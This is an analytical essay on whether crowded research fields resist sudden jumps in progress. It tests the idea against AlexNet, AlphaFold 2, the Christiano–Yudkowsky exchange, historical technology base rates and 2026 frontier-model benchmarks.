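The excuse would also make the hypothesis useless for forecasting. Every large field includes people who are trying something unusual, so it always has uncrowded corners. Suppose that 20 groups each pursue an approach of their own, and that each has an independent 5% chance per round of jumping far ahead of the whole field:

chance of at least one jump = 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

This field has many competitors, yet large jumps still happen in most rounds. The forecasting rule works only if unusual approaches hardly ever beat the best existing result in a crowded field. If each had a 0.5% chance of doing so, for example, there would be a large jump in about one round in ten.

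A new approach may well be less likely to succeed in a crowded field, since a large field sets a high bar for newcomers. Unusual entries at ImageNet mostly failed, including MIT's brain-inspired program in 2010 and the classifier from INRIA and Xerox in 2012. AlexNet succeeded, but one example doesn't show how often rare approaches succeed in crowded fields.

Another participant defended Christiano on startups by counting the failures as well as the successes. If startups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, small outsiders would be beating large incumbents. If they earned 10%, their occasional successes would look like the normal reward for taking risks. The original objector replied that a steady average return doesn't make the path of a technology steady. That seems right for contests, because a record keeps only the best score, so nineteen failed approaches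 don't reduce the jump from one success.

### Narrower fields should be jumpier

Someone else in the discussion didn't see the boundary as a problem, because they took the hypothesis to predict that progress should be jumpier the more narrowly we draw it. Progress in a broad field is an average over many narrow ones, which smooths out most of their jumps. If one of 25 equally important subfields gains five years in a single step, the average gains only 0.2 years.

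The objector thought this made a lot of sense but asked how to weight the subfields. The Manhattan Project might look like a small step when averaged over all military technology, even though its effects were enormous.

A further difficulty is that one new approach may improve many subfields together. For m equally variable subfields, in which any two have a correlation of c, the ups and downs of the average compare with those of a single subfield as follows:

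variability of the average ÷ variability of one subfield = √(c + (1 − c) ÷ m)

Averaging over 25 subfields removes 80% of the variability if they are unrelated, but only 28% if the correlation between them is 0.5. Neural networks had improved speech recognition before they won at ImageNet, and improved protein structure prediction a few years later. Defining a field broadly therefore smooths out jumps from general-purpose methods less than jumps from specialised ones, although the years between these successes also spread out their combined effect.

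The graded prediction can be tested, but only on many fields whose boundaries are set beforehand. A jump in one contest can't refute it, because even a broad field should have occasional jumps.

The argument also applies better to tasks than to approaches. Dividing image recognition into dog breeds, road signs and handwriting should give jumpier records, because each task has fewer people and fewer sources of progress. Narrowing the field to one approach may do the opposite. Within DeepMind, AlphaFold 2 came from a long series of moderate gains, and the jump appeared only on GDT_TS, the measure DeepMind shared with everyone else. Narrowing the field to end-to-end folding at DeepMind therefore leaves few competitors, but not much of a jump either.

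### Attention before the crossover point

In reply to the boundary objection, Christiano argues that nobody in a small field pays attention to a new approach until it has taken the lead, whereas people in a large field usually notice it well before then and invest a significant fraction of what the established approach receives. A forecaster can then track the progress of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the other.

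Unlike the excuse, this reply could be proved wrong. If a new approach wins in a large field after almost everyone has ignored it, Christiano's account of large fields is wrong about that case.

Most ImageNet teams took up convolutional networks only after AlexNet. One team in six used one in 2012, and 16 out of 18 did a year later. Another participant in the discussion had argued that new technologies should often follow this pattern. Few people invest in a technology while it is still worse than its rival, which leaves plenty of room for it to improve quickly once everyone switches. Early cars existed for years while people kept investing in horses, and knowing about those cars would have done little to protect the investors. Christiano thinks the history of cars supports his view, because many bad cars came before the good ones and cars replaced horses slowly.

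The field needs the same boundary when we judge whether it was crowded and whether AlexNet's approach should have received early attention. If image classification in 2012 consisted of only AlexNet and its four able rivals, one could reasonably say it was too small for anyone to expect early attention. But a field that small isn't crowded, so AlexNet would be weak evidence about crowded fields. If the field also includes the hundreds of people who worked on related contests, it was crowded, and most of them overlooked an approach that had been setting records on smaller pictures.

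CASP fits Christiano's account better, at least for deep learning in general. Jinbo Xu's 2016 paper drew attention quickly, and the leading groups adopted deep networks within one or two contests. But they weren't working on the system that won in 2020, because DeepMind had kept it private.

At the average pace of 1.7 points a month, worked out earlier from John Jumper's recollections, that system would have made up its initial 2-point deficit about six weeks after October 2018. It would have been roughly level with the first AlphaFold at the CASP13 conference that December, and would then have kept improving out of public view for almost a year and a half. Real progress was surely less steady than this, so the system may have caught up later.

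AlphaFold 2 is close to the exception Christiano allowed for large private projects. His example was a team that puts in 20 person-years before announcing anything. DeepMind had about ten people on the problem in 2018 and named 19 equal contributors in 2020. Over the 19 months from October 2018 to the start of CASP14, teams of those sizes would put in 16 to 30 person-years.

The exception explains AlphaFold 2 well, but it makes the rule less useful to outside forecasters, who can't count the people on a secret project or plot its scores. Christiano thought such surprises were becoming rarer as AI grew, because a project of a given size makes up a smaller share of a larger field. That may be true of AI as a whole, but protein structure prediction was still small enough for 20 or 30 person-years to matter a great deal.

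Outsiders did have a general warning. From early 2019, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031 above 80%. The date probably surprised them. AlphaFold 2 also fell short of the question's strict definition of a breakthrough, so the forecast is only a loose guide to what they expected.

### The 2021 exchange about AlphaFold 2

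In his 2018 essay, Christiano asked people who expect abrupt progress to name historical examples. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this request on 14 September, and Yudkowsky's examples included nuclear weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold 2. He accepted that AlphaFold 2's components had precedents scattered around AI research, but for him the important fact was that "Deepmind alone actually knows how to combine that stuff" into something so complicated without an earlier example to copy.

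Yudkowsky also thought AlphaFold 2 refuted the expectation, which he associated with Robin Hanson, that somebody else will already have built something 90% as good. The CASP14 scores support him. On the hard targets, the best models from all other groups averaged 66.5, or 79% of AlphaFold 2's 84.6. Mohammed AlQuraishi notes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that random predictions score around 20. If we measure from 20 instead of zero, the figure falls to 72%.

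His explanation also agrees with what came out later about the method. Several groups had one or two of the ingredients, but only DeepMind had put them all together. But the explanation also lets a defender of the hypothesis define the field more narrowly. If almost no other laboratory could combine so many ideas, the defender can count only laboratories with that ability and say that DeepMind was alone in its field. The same argument would work for any winner, since every winner has some combination of people and skills that its rivals lack.

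Christiano replied that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people were working on the problem. He guessed its value was "pretty small".

Christiano was more specific ten days later, in a conversation on 24 September, when he predicted that AlphaFold's manpower would turn out to be large relative to that of the other contest entrants. Yudkowsky expected that DeepMind had used perhaps 20 deep learning researchers, while earlier efforts had used at most one to three less impressive ones. He also thought that a team of one to three wouldn't have come anywhere near AlphaFold 2 even with a thousand times as much computing power, because it wouldn't have thought of DeepMind's approach.

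Yudkowsky's figure for DeepMind was very close to the 19 equal contributors listed in the contest slides by Jumper and colleagues. AlQuraishi estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the rest of the field had dozens of academic groups, with researchers in the low hundreds. If that means 40 groups and 200 people, the average group had five members, and DeepMind's team was nearly four times as large as the average rival but only about a tenth as large as all its rivals together.

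Christiano's prediction is therefore right if the comparison is with one competing group, but wrong if it is with the whole field. Earlier in the conversation he had measured a project's size against all the work on the problem, which favours the second comparison. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if a team the size of all earlier efforts combined could dominate, especially if those efforts were badly coordinated. DeepMind was much smaller than that, but the academics did coordinate badly, since they kept their methods secret between contests.

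By the end, Christiano accepted that protein folding was a "datapoint against my view", but he didn't think it was much evidence. He also described AlexNet as a big win by a group small relative to its field. He predicted that such wins would become smaller and rarer in any industry as it grows.

### Value and research cost

Christiano preferred to judge jumps by money because this avoids arguments about who counts as a competitor. He gave the example of Zen, a Go program written mostly by one person. People could argue indefinitely about whether Zen faced serious competition, but they clearly care about a product that is worth a lot of money.

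His test compares what an advance is worth with what it cost to find. If a company spends $10 million on research and gets something worth $5 million, the jump doesn't trouble him, however large it looks on a graph. Even $100 million wouldn't, if somebody had picked the project out because it worked. He is surprised only when the value is far above the cost:

surprising if (value of the advance ÷ cost of the research) is well above 10

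Later in September, he described a different version. It would count against him if a DeepMind demonstration created value comparable to everything the company had ever spent on research, and Google's other AI laboratory couldn't have produced the same thing.

The result for AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on which cost is used. Using the earlier guess of $11.4 million for staff, and leaving out computing, the first version requires a value well above $114 million. Suppose determining a structure by experiment costs a laboratory $100,000. AlphaFold 2 would reach $114 million by replacing 1,140 experiments, about a tenth of the structures that laboratories add to the public collection in a year. If DeepMind's total research spending was $3 billion, which is also a guess, the second version requires replacing 30,000 experiments, or two and a half years' worth.

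Only the value of having the program early should count. If other groups would have matched it four years later, it has to earn its $114 million in those four years, which means replacing 285 experiments a year. AlphaFold 2 seems likely to have replaced at least that many, although nobody has measured it this way and a prediction is rarely a complete substitute for an experiment.

Later use supports the same conclusion. Reporting on the 2022 contest, Nature's *After AlphaFold* quoted Yang Zhang, whose group had been among the leaders before DeepMind arrived: "Everyone is using AlphaFold." Christiano's guess of a small value now looks too low.

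Wide use among structure predictors still doesn't show how valuable the program is, since their models are useful only if they help somebody else. AlQuraishi expected little short-term effect on drug discovery, because most of the cost of a drug comes in later stages of development. He was much more hopeful about basic biology, where a rough structure is often enough. In his informal Twitter poll of biologists, around 80% of respondents were pretty or very excited by AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and about 10% felt "meh".

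Income is no better a guide, since DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away. Yudkowsky had raised the general problem with Christiano when they discussed AI coding assistants, saying that competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value its product creates.

Even a precise figure wouldn't settle the dispute about crowding. Suppose AlphaFold 2 was worth a hundred times its cost. This could mean a hard-working field had missed an enormous opportunity, which would count against the hypothesis. It could also mean the field had received far too little money for such a valuable problem, as AlQuraishi argued about drug companies. That would fit the hypothesis, which predicts cheap jumps in neglected fields.

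A high value for protein structures would count more strongly against Christiano's wider view. He said this view rested on the beliefs that valuable advances generally take a lot of work and that large rewards attract more people. He was slightly less confident in the second belief, which failed in this case if protein structures were worth so much and industry hardly tried to predict them.

### The first flight and the favourable stretch

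Cotra compares AlexNet with the Wright brothers' first flight, which is another way to fit a jump into Christiano's view. On this account, AlexNet was an early prototype, and the economically important part of deep learning's history came later.

The comparison fits AlexNet's commercial importance but not its score, because the other ILSVRC teams were also trying to lower top-5 error. A closer parallel would be an aeroplane entering and winning a contest for airships.

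Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested two explanations for why so few people had competed with the Wright brothers. The brothers may have known something important that others didn't, or many people may have seen roughly how to build an aeroplane but also seen that it wouldn't make them rich. Christiano's view was between the two. He thought the brothers did know a little that others didn't, but that it usually takes many such pieces of knowledge to make something valuable, and more of them the longer people have searched an area.

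Neither of Bensinger's explanations fits ImageNet well. The other teams wanted a lower error rate, and the July 2012 paper was public. They probably didn't believe that convolutional networks would work so well on large photographs, or couldn't learn to train them in time.

Bensinger also questioned the general claim that new things start small. He argued that physics is unaffected by what people consider important, so the power of a prototype depends on how that particular technology works. AlphaFold 2 supports his argument because it was already near experimental accuracy for most targets when outsiders first saw it. Christiano could answer that the first AlphaFold was the prototype and that it, too, came with a public warning.

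The move of neural networks onto graphics processors, Shulman's favourable stretch, explains AlexNet's timing better than the number of competitors does, because cheap graphics cards and a million labelled photographs had only recently become available. If this is the main explanation, then with more competitors the jump might have come a year or two earlier and been almost as large.

AlphaFold 2 did not benefit from a comparable change in hardware or data. Anyone who defends the hypothesis by attributing AlexNet's success to a favourable period therefore needs a different explanation for AlphaFold 2, such as the arrival of a large laboratory. Both explanations may be true, but each exception makes the hypothesis harder to use for prediction.

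### A boundary fixed in advance

Christiano showed during the debate how to avoid most of these arguments. He said it would count significantly against his view if, within the next year, DeepMind beat Google Brain at machine translation with a tenth of the computing power. He specified the task, the established competitor, the size of the jump and the deadline. It doesn't matter which method DeepMind uses or how many others have tried that method.

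The same idea gives a general rule for judging jumps:

- Before the result, choose the measure that competitors are trying to improve, and count every able team that is working on it. This is the field.
- List the approaches that anyone could identify from public work a year before the result, and record what share of the able teams uses each one.
- After the result, keep the boundary where it was. A jump in a crowded field counts against the hypothesis, whatever share the winning approach had.

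The measure should set the boundary because forecasters want to predict the accuracy of next year's best program, whether the improvement comes from a popular method or a rare one. The winning approach's share still matters. If it was small, forecasters should have watched the unusual entries more closely, and Christiano's expectation of early investment was wrong. If it was large, the rare-approach version can't explain the jump.

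Applied in hindsight to the two contests, the rule gives the following results. The count of rivals leaves out the winner itself.

| | ImageNet 2012 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure that fixes the boundary | Top-5 error | GDT_TS on hard targets |
| Able rivals | Four | About ten |
| Size of the jump on most cautious assumptions | 2 to 7 years | 2 to 7 years |
| Winning approach, as publicly known a year before | Convolutional networks | Deep networks applied to alignments |
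| Share of able rivals using it | None | Most |
| Verdict on the hypothesis | Weakly against | Moderately against |

The verdict on ImageNet is weak because there were only four able rivals, and a clear test requires ten. Someone who counts only the contest's entrants could fairly call the case neutral. CASP14 had enough able groups, and most of them already used deep learning, so most of the usual excuses don't apply. The verdict on CASP14 is still only moderate, because the jump was probably less than ten years of progress and DeepMind was much larger than a typical rival.

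People could reasonably apply the rule in different ways. They could define the measure as "top-5 error at the ILSVRC" or as "accuracy at classifying photographs", which many more people were working on. They could also divide the approaches more or less finely. End-to-end networks for proteins were public by 2018, so a careful observer in 2019 could have listed them separately and found only a few groups working on them. This would change CASP14's share from "most" to "few" and make the jump look more like AlexNet's. It wouldn't change the verdict, because about ten able groups would still have been trying to raise the same score.

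## How much two chosen cases can prove

People write about ImageNet and CASP because a program made a large jump in each contest, and they write far less about crowded fields where no program did. One weak and one moderate verdict against the hypothesis would together make a fairly good case if the two contests had been drawn at random from a list of crowded fields, but selecting them for their jumps weakens that case.

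### Why the quiet fields matter

Suppose a crowded field has a 5% chance of a jump at some point in its history if the few-competitors hypothesis is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. Both numbers are invented. A field that jumps then favours "false" by 4 to 1, since 20% is four times 5%. A field that stays quiet favours "true", but only by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19 to 1. If the fields are independent, we can multiply these factors:

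odds of "false" to "true" = (0.20 ÷ 0.05)^(number of jumps) × (0.80 ÷ 0.95)^(number of quiet fields)

| Crowded fields examined | Jumps found | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 to 1 for "false" |
| 8 | 2 | 5.7 to 1 for "false" |
| 18 | 2 | About even |
| 20 | 2 | 1.4 to 1 for "true" |
| 30 | 2 | 7.7 to 1 for "true" |

Every row has the same two jumps and differs only in the number of quiet fields. It takes about eight quiet fields to cancel one jump. Nobody can tell which row applies without counting the quiet fields, even if they know everything about AlexNet and AlphaFold 2.

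The odds also depend on how large an effect the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is that crowding only halves the chance of a jump, from 20% to 10%, two jumps in eight fields favour its being false by just 2 to 1.

The table assumes that somebody kept a full count. If people instead search until they have two striking examples and ignore the rest, we learn only that at least two fields jumped. Among 20 fields, the chance of that is 26% if the hypothesis is true and 93% if it is false, so the examples are still evidence against the hypothesis, by a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Among 100 fields, the chances are 96% and nearly 100%, so we learn almost nothing from the two examples. Machine learning has hundreds of benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare programs), so the 100-field case may be closer to our situation.

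Choosing cases for their large jumps probably also exaggerates the size of those jumps. A measured lead is partly luck, such as an unusually slow year in the baseline, and the largest of many leads tend to owe the most to luck. This is a bigger worry for AlexNet than for AlphaFold 2, because AlexNet's baseline is a single year's gain.

### Other contested measures

Chess has one of the longest records, which the Swedish Chess Computer Association has kept since the 1980s. It includes the 2007 jump of a bit over five years' progress, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in it.

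The jumps at ImageNet were smaller after 2012. Measured on the logarithmic scale against the previous year's gain, the winners of 2014 and 2017 were seven or eight months ahead, and the other later winners were ahead by less.

The film rental company Netflix ran a much larger contest, which thousands of teams entered. In 2006 it offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings with an error 10% lower than its own program's. The best improvement was 8.4% after the first year, 9.4% after the second and 10.1% at the end in 2009. Another team matched the winning score but submitted it 20 minutes later. The gains shrank each year, so none after the first year was ahead of trend.

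Machine translation is a more surprising case, because the transformer came from it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) tested the transformer on a standard English–German task in *Attention Is All You Need*. The score, BLEU, measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The best published score had risen from 20.7 in 2014 to 26.3 in September 2016, or about 2.5 points a year. The transformer reached 28.4 in June 2017. At the earlier pace, those 2.1 points would have taken ten months, and they took nine. One of the most influential inventions in the history of AI was therefore about a month ahead of trend on the task its designers built it for. (Laboratories computed BLEU in slightly different ways, so the month isn't exact.)

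Speech recognition is harder to classify. In 2012 Hinton and researchers from four laboratories published a review, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. On one set of recorded phone calls, a neural network trained on 309 hours of speech got 18.5% of words wrong, while the older method got 27.4% wrong with the same training data. The reduction of about a third was similar to AlexNet's. But the older method got 18.6% wrong when trained on about 2,000 hours, so the neural network barely beat the record. Progress then became fast, and Microsoft and IBM alternated in the lead. Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% in October 2016, IBM 5.5% in March 2017, and Microsoft 5.1% in August 2017.

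A fair test would use contests with a complete list of records, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible. Contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, about one every nine days. An analysis in METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research by an organisation that evaluates AI models, separates the contributions of people from those of AI agents. One reader of the list ran a statistical test and put the sharpest break at the twelfth record. With a few dozen lists like this, a researcher could start to estimate how often large jumps happen in crowded fields.

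### How AI Impacts and Sempere chose their cases

AI Impacts and the forecaster Nuño Sempere have both tried to find out how common jumps are in technology generally.

AI Impacts researchers looked for jumps by gathering candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then collecting data on the promising ones. Of the 38 trends they measured, 20 (53%) contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) contained a jump of at least a hundred years that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to jump, they treat these shares only as loose upper bounds. AlexNet was among their candidates but fell short of ten years. They last updated the collection substantially in April 2020, some months before AlphaFold 2's win.

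To get a sample that nobody had picked for its jumps, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, or 24% of the list. Sempere guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large, clear jumps, or roughly one technology in ten.

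This removes one kind of selection but relies heavily on one person's judgement. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already measured eight of the technologies on the list. Sempere had classed nearly all of these as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in three. Wikipedia's editors may also find it easier to remember technologies that arrived dramatically than ones that developed gradually.

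Sempere's list allows a rough check of the idea that narrower fields are more prone to jumps. Sempere sorted the technologies into broad and narrow groups by intuition and found big jumps in 24% of each. Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad group (29% against 10%), contrary to the idea. But the groups are small, and a broad technology has more places where a reader might spot a jump.

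Neither base rate can replace the 5% or the 20%. AI Impacts and Sempere counted jumps over the whole history of a technology, sometimes several centuries, while the ILSVRC's classification task ran for eight years. AI Impacts also gives an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, which would mean a 1% chance in a ten-year contest, but it counts a jump as large only if it equals at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Nobody thinks AlexNet or AlphaFold 2 was that far ahead.

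More seriously, neither count records how many competitors there were. The hypothesis is about the difference between crowded and empty fields, but a base rate for technology in general combines them.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how each of AI Impacts' ten largest clear jumps came about, and some of them fit the hypothesis well. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because one engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought that was a good idea, and the ship never attracted enough customers. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, while the earlier record was around one mile. The army wanted to frighten Parisians from far away, and the height was a side effect, so this was a jump in a neglected measure.

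In 1919, several crews were competing for a large *Daily Mail* prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Alcock and Brown won, crossing about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Grace attributes the jump to a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. More competitors might have brought the date forward, but the first plane to arrive would still have been far faster than a ship. Convolutional networks may have been in a similar position before 2012, getting better with small pictures but unable to use large photographs until the data and the graphics cards existed.

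Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are another awkward case. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, higher than theory seemed to allow. This set off a rapid series of discoveries in similar materials. The biggest jump came the next year, after many researchers had entered the field, with a material that worked at over 90 degrees and was 140 years ahead of trend.

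AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the energy of particle accelerators or the capacity of telecommunications cables. Governments and large companies spent heavily on both, so the lack of such jumps fits the hypothesis. These few cases suggest a loose connection between crowded fields and steady progress, with exceptions, but Grace didn't set out to measure it.

### Frontier models in 2026

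The most advanced language models offer a test that was not available in 2021. The field is well funded, and the research group Epoch AI has data on models that at least thirteen developers, from OpenAI to Alibaba, released in the first eight months of 2026. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have held the record on this index since September 2024, so the number of able competitors is again much smaller than the number of entrants.

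Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 169. A gain of five points looks large until we compare it with the trend, which has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 168 that week, so Fable 5.2 was six points above it:

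6 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.43 years, or about five months ahead

Fable 5.2 was only slightly ahead, and its score was also just inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. About a week later, by 17 November, Epoch AI was reporting that a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied it.

Leads were longer when fewer companies could compete. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place on the index for about a year from March 2023, and that no later model has held it for much more than three months. When Anthropic released GPT-4's closest rival that July, GPT-4 was still almost seven points ahead, about a year of progress at the pace of the time. This fits the hypothesis, but progress on the index has also become more than twice as fast, which would shorten leads even if the number of competitors had stayed the same.

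AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is useless here because even an enormous leap in a fast-moving field equals only a few years of progress. A model ten years ahead of trend would have to beat the trend by 140 points, and the whole distance from Meta's smallest LLaMA model of February 2023 to Fable 5.2 is 78. In the discussion of Sempere's list, one participant made a similar calculation for spending and found that a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing ten thousand times as much as the largest public projects of the time, would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

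The change in pace is more striking than any single record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted later scores on four measures of capability. On three of them, it found strong evidence of a speed-up, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of notes that has kept growing since then, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that what looks like a speed-up across the whole field began at OpenAI, then its leader. On this reading, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

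With so few models, it can be hard to tell a jump from a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models. He or she found that the points fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest model family, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had ruled out a jump alone.

### The fall in pretraining loss

A much sharper break appears in the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI kept these figures private until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate, analysed them with two colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026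 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

At the new pace, the loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old pace. By AI Impacts' formula, that put OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend, well within the range of estimates for AlexNet. But OpenAI got there through a series of models, so this is a faster trend rather than a single jump. The fit also describes only one company.

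The old pace may not have been normal. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then gained two years of research progress at once. If so, the stall made the baseline too flat, as the quiet decade did at CASP, and much of the apparent lead comes from catching up. Mowshowitz also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

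Evidence from other companies is only starting to appear. Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a steep drop for an unreleased model from November. Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, so the two curves can show whether both trends changed slope but not which company is ahead.

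The benchmark indexes didn't break from their trend when OpenAI's loss did. Kaplan points out that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code, so loss and benchmark scores needn't move together. METR has suggested another reason, which is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Either way, an outsider who followed only the public scores would have missed the break, much as outsiders missed AlphaFold 2's progress before CASP14.

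### A new test

The most dramatic scores of the year came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

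Two companies made roughly the same leap, so it wasn't a jump by one team. A new test also has no earlier trend to jump from, and a percentage score makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose that ability rises at a constant rate and that the score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability))

If ability rises by the same amount from March to July as from July to November, a score that starts at 1% and ends at 70.3% will be only about 13% in July. That is a gain of 12 points in the first four months and 57 in the next four. Scores on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar history. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later.

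| Measure | Change in 2026 | What kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Record rose from 169 to 174 in November | Small lead by one company, on a trend that several share |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell seven times as fast from February | Faster trend at one company, perhaps partly catching up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | From under 1% to 70.3% and 79% | Several companies working through a new test |

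### The count so far

Chess, film ratings, translation and frontier models are four crowded fields that were not chosen for their jumps. Four is too few for a serious estimate but enough to try the calculation. The table applies the same two thresholds, two years and ten years, to every field so that a jump means the same thing in each. Smaller jumps are more common whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the invented probabilities are higher for the two-year threshold. ImageNet and CASP count as jumps at two years but not at ten, based on the more cautious estimates of their size. Frontier models count as having no jump because the boundary rule uses the measure that competitors share, which is benchmark performance, not one company's loss.

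| Threshold | Chance of a jump if the hypothesis is true, and if it is false | The four fields alone | With ImageNet and CASP added as if drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 5%, 20% | No jumps: 2 to 1 for the hypothesis | No jumps: 2.8 to 1 for it |
| Two years | 15%, 40% | One jump (chess): about even | Three jumps: 6.7 to 1 against it |

The ten-year row is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these fields had little or no chance to make a ten-year jump. Translation and frontier models were improving too fast for any program to get ten years ahead, and the Netflix Prize lasted only three years.

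The only figure that counts against the hypothesis is the 6.7 to 1, and it ignores the fact that ImageNet and CASP were chosen for their jumps. Without those two cases, the evidence is close to neutral. More detail about AlexNet won't change that, but a longer list of contests could. For twenty crowded contests chosen before anyone looked at their curves, all with enough room and history for a two-year jump, the invented chances give about three expected jumps if the hypothesis is true and eight if it is false.
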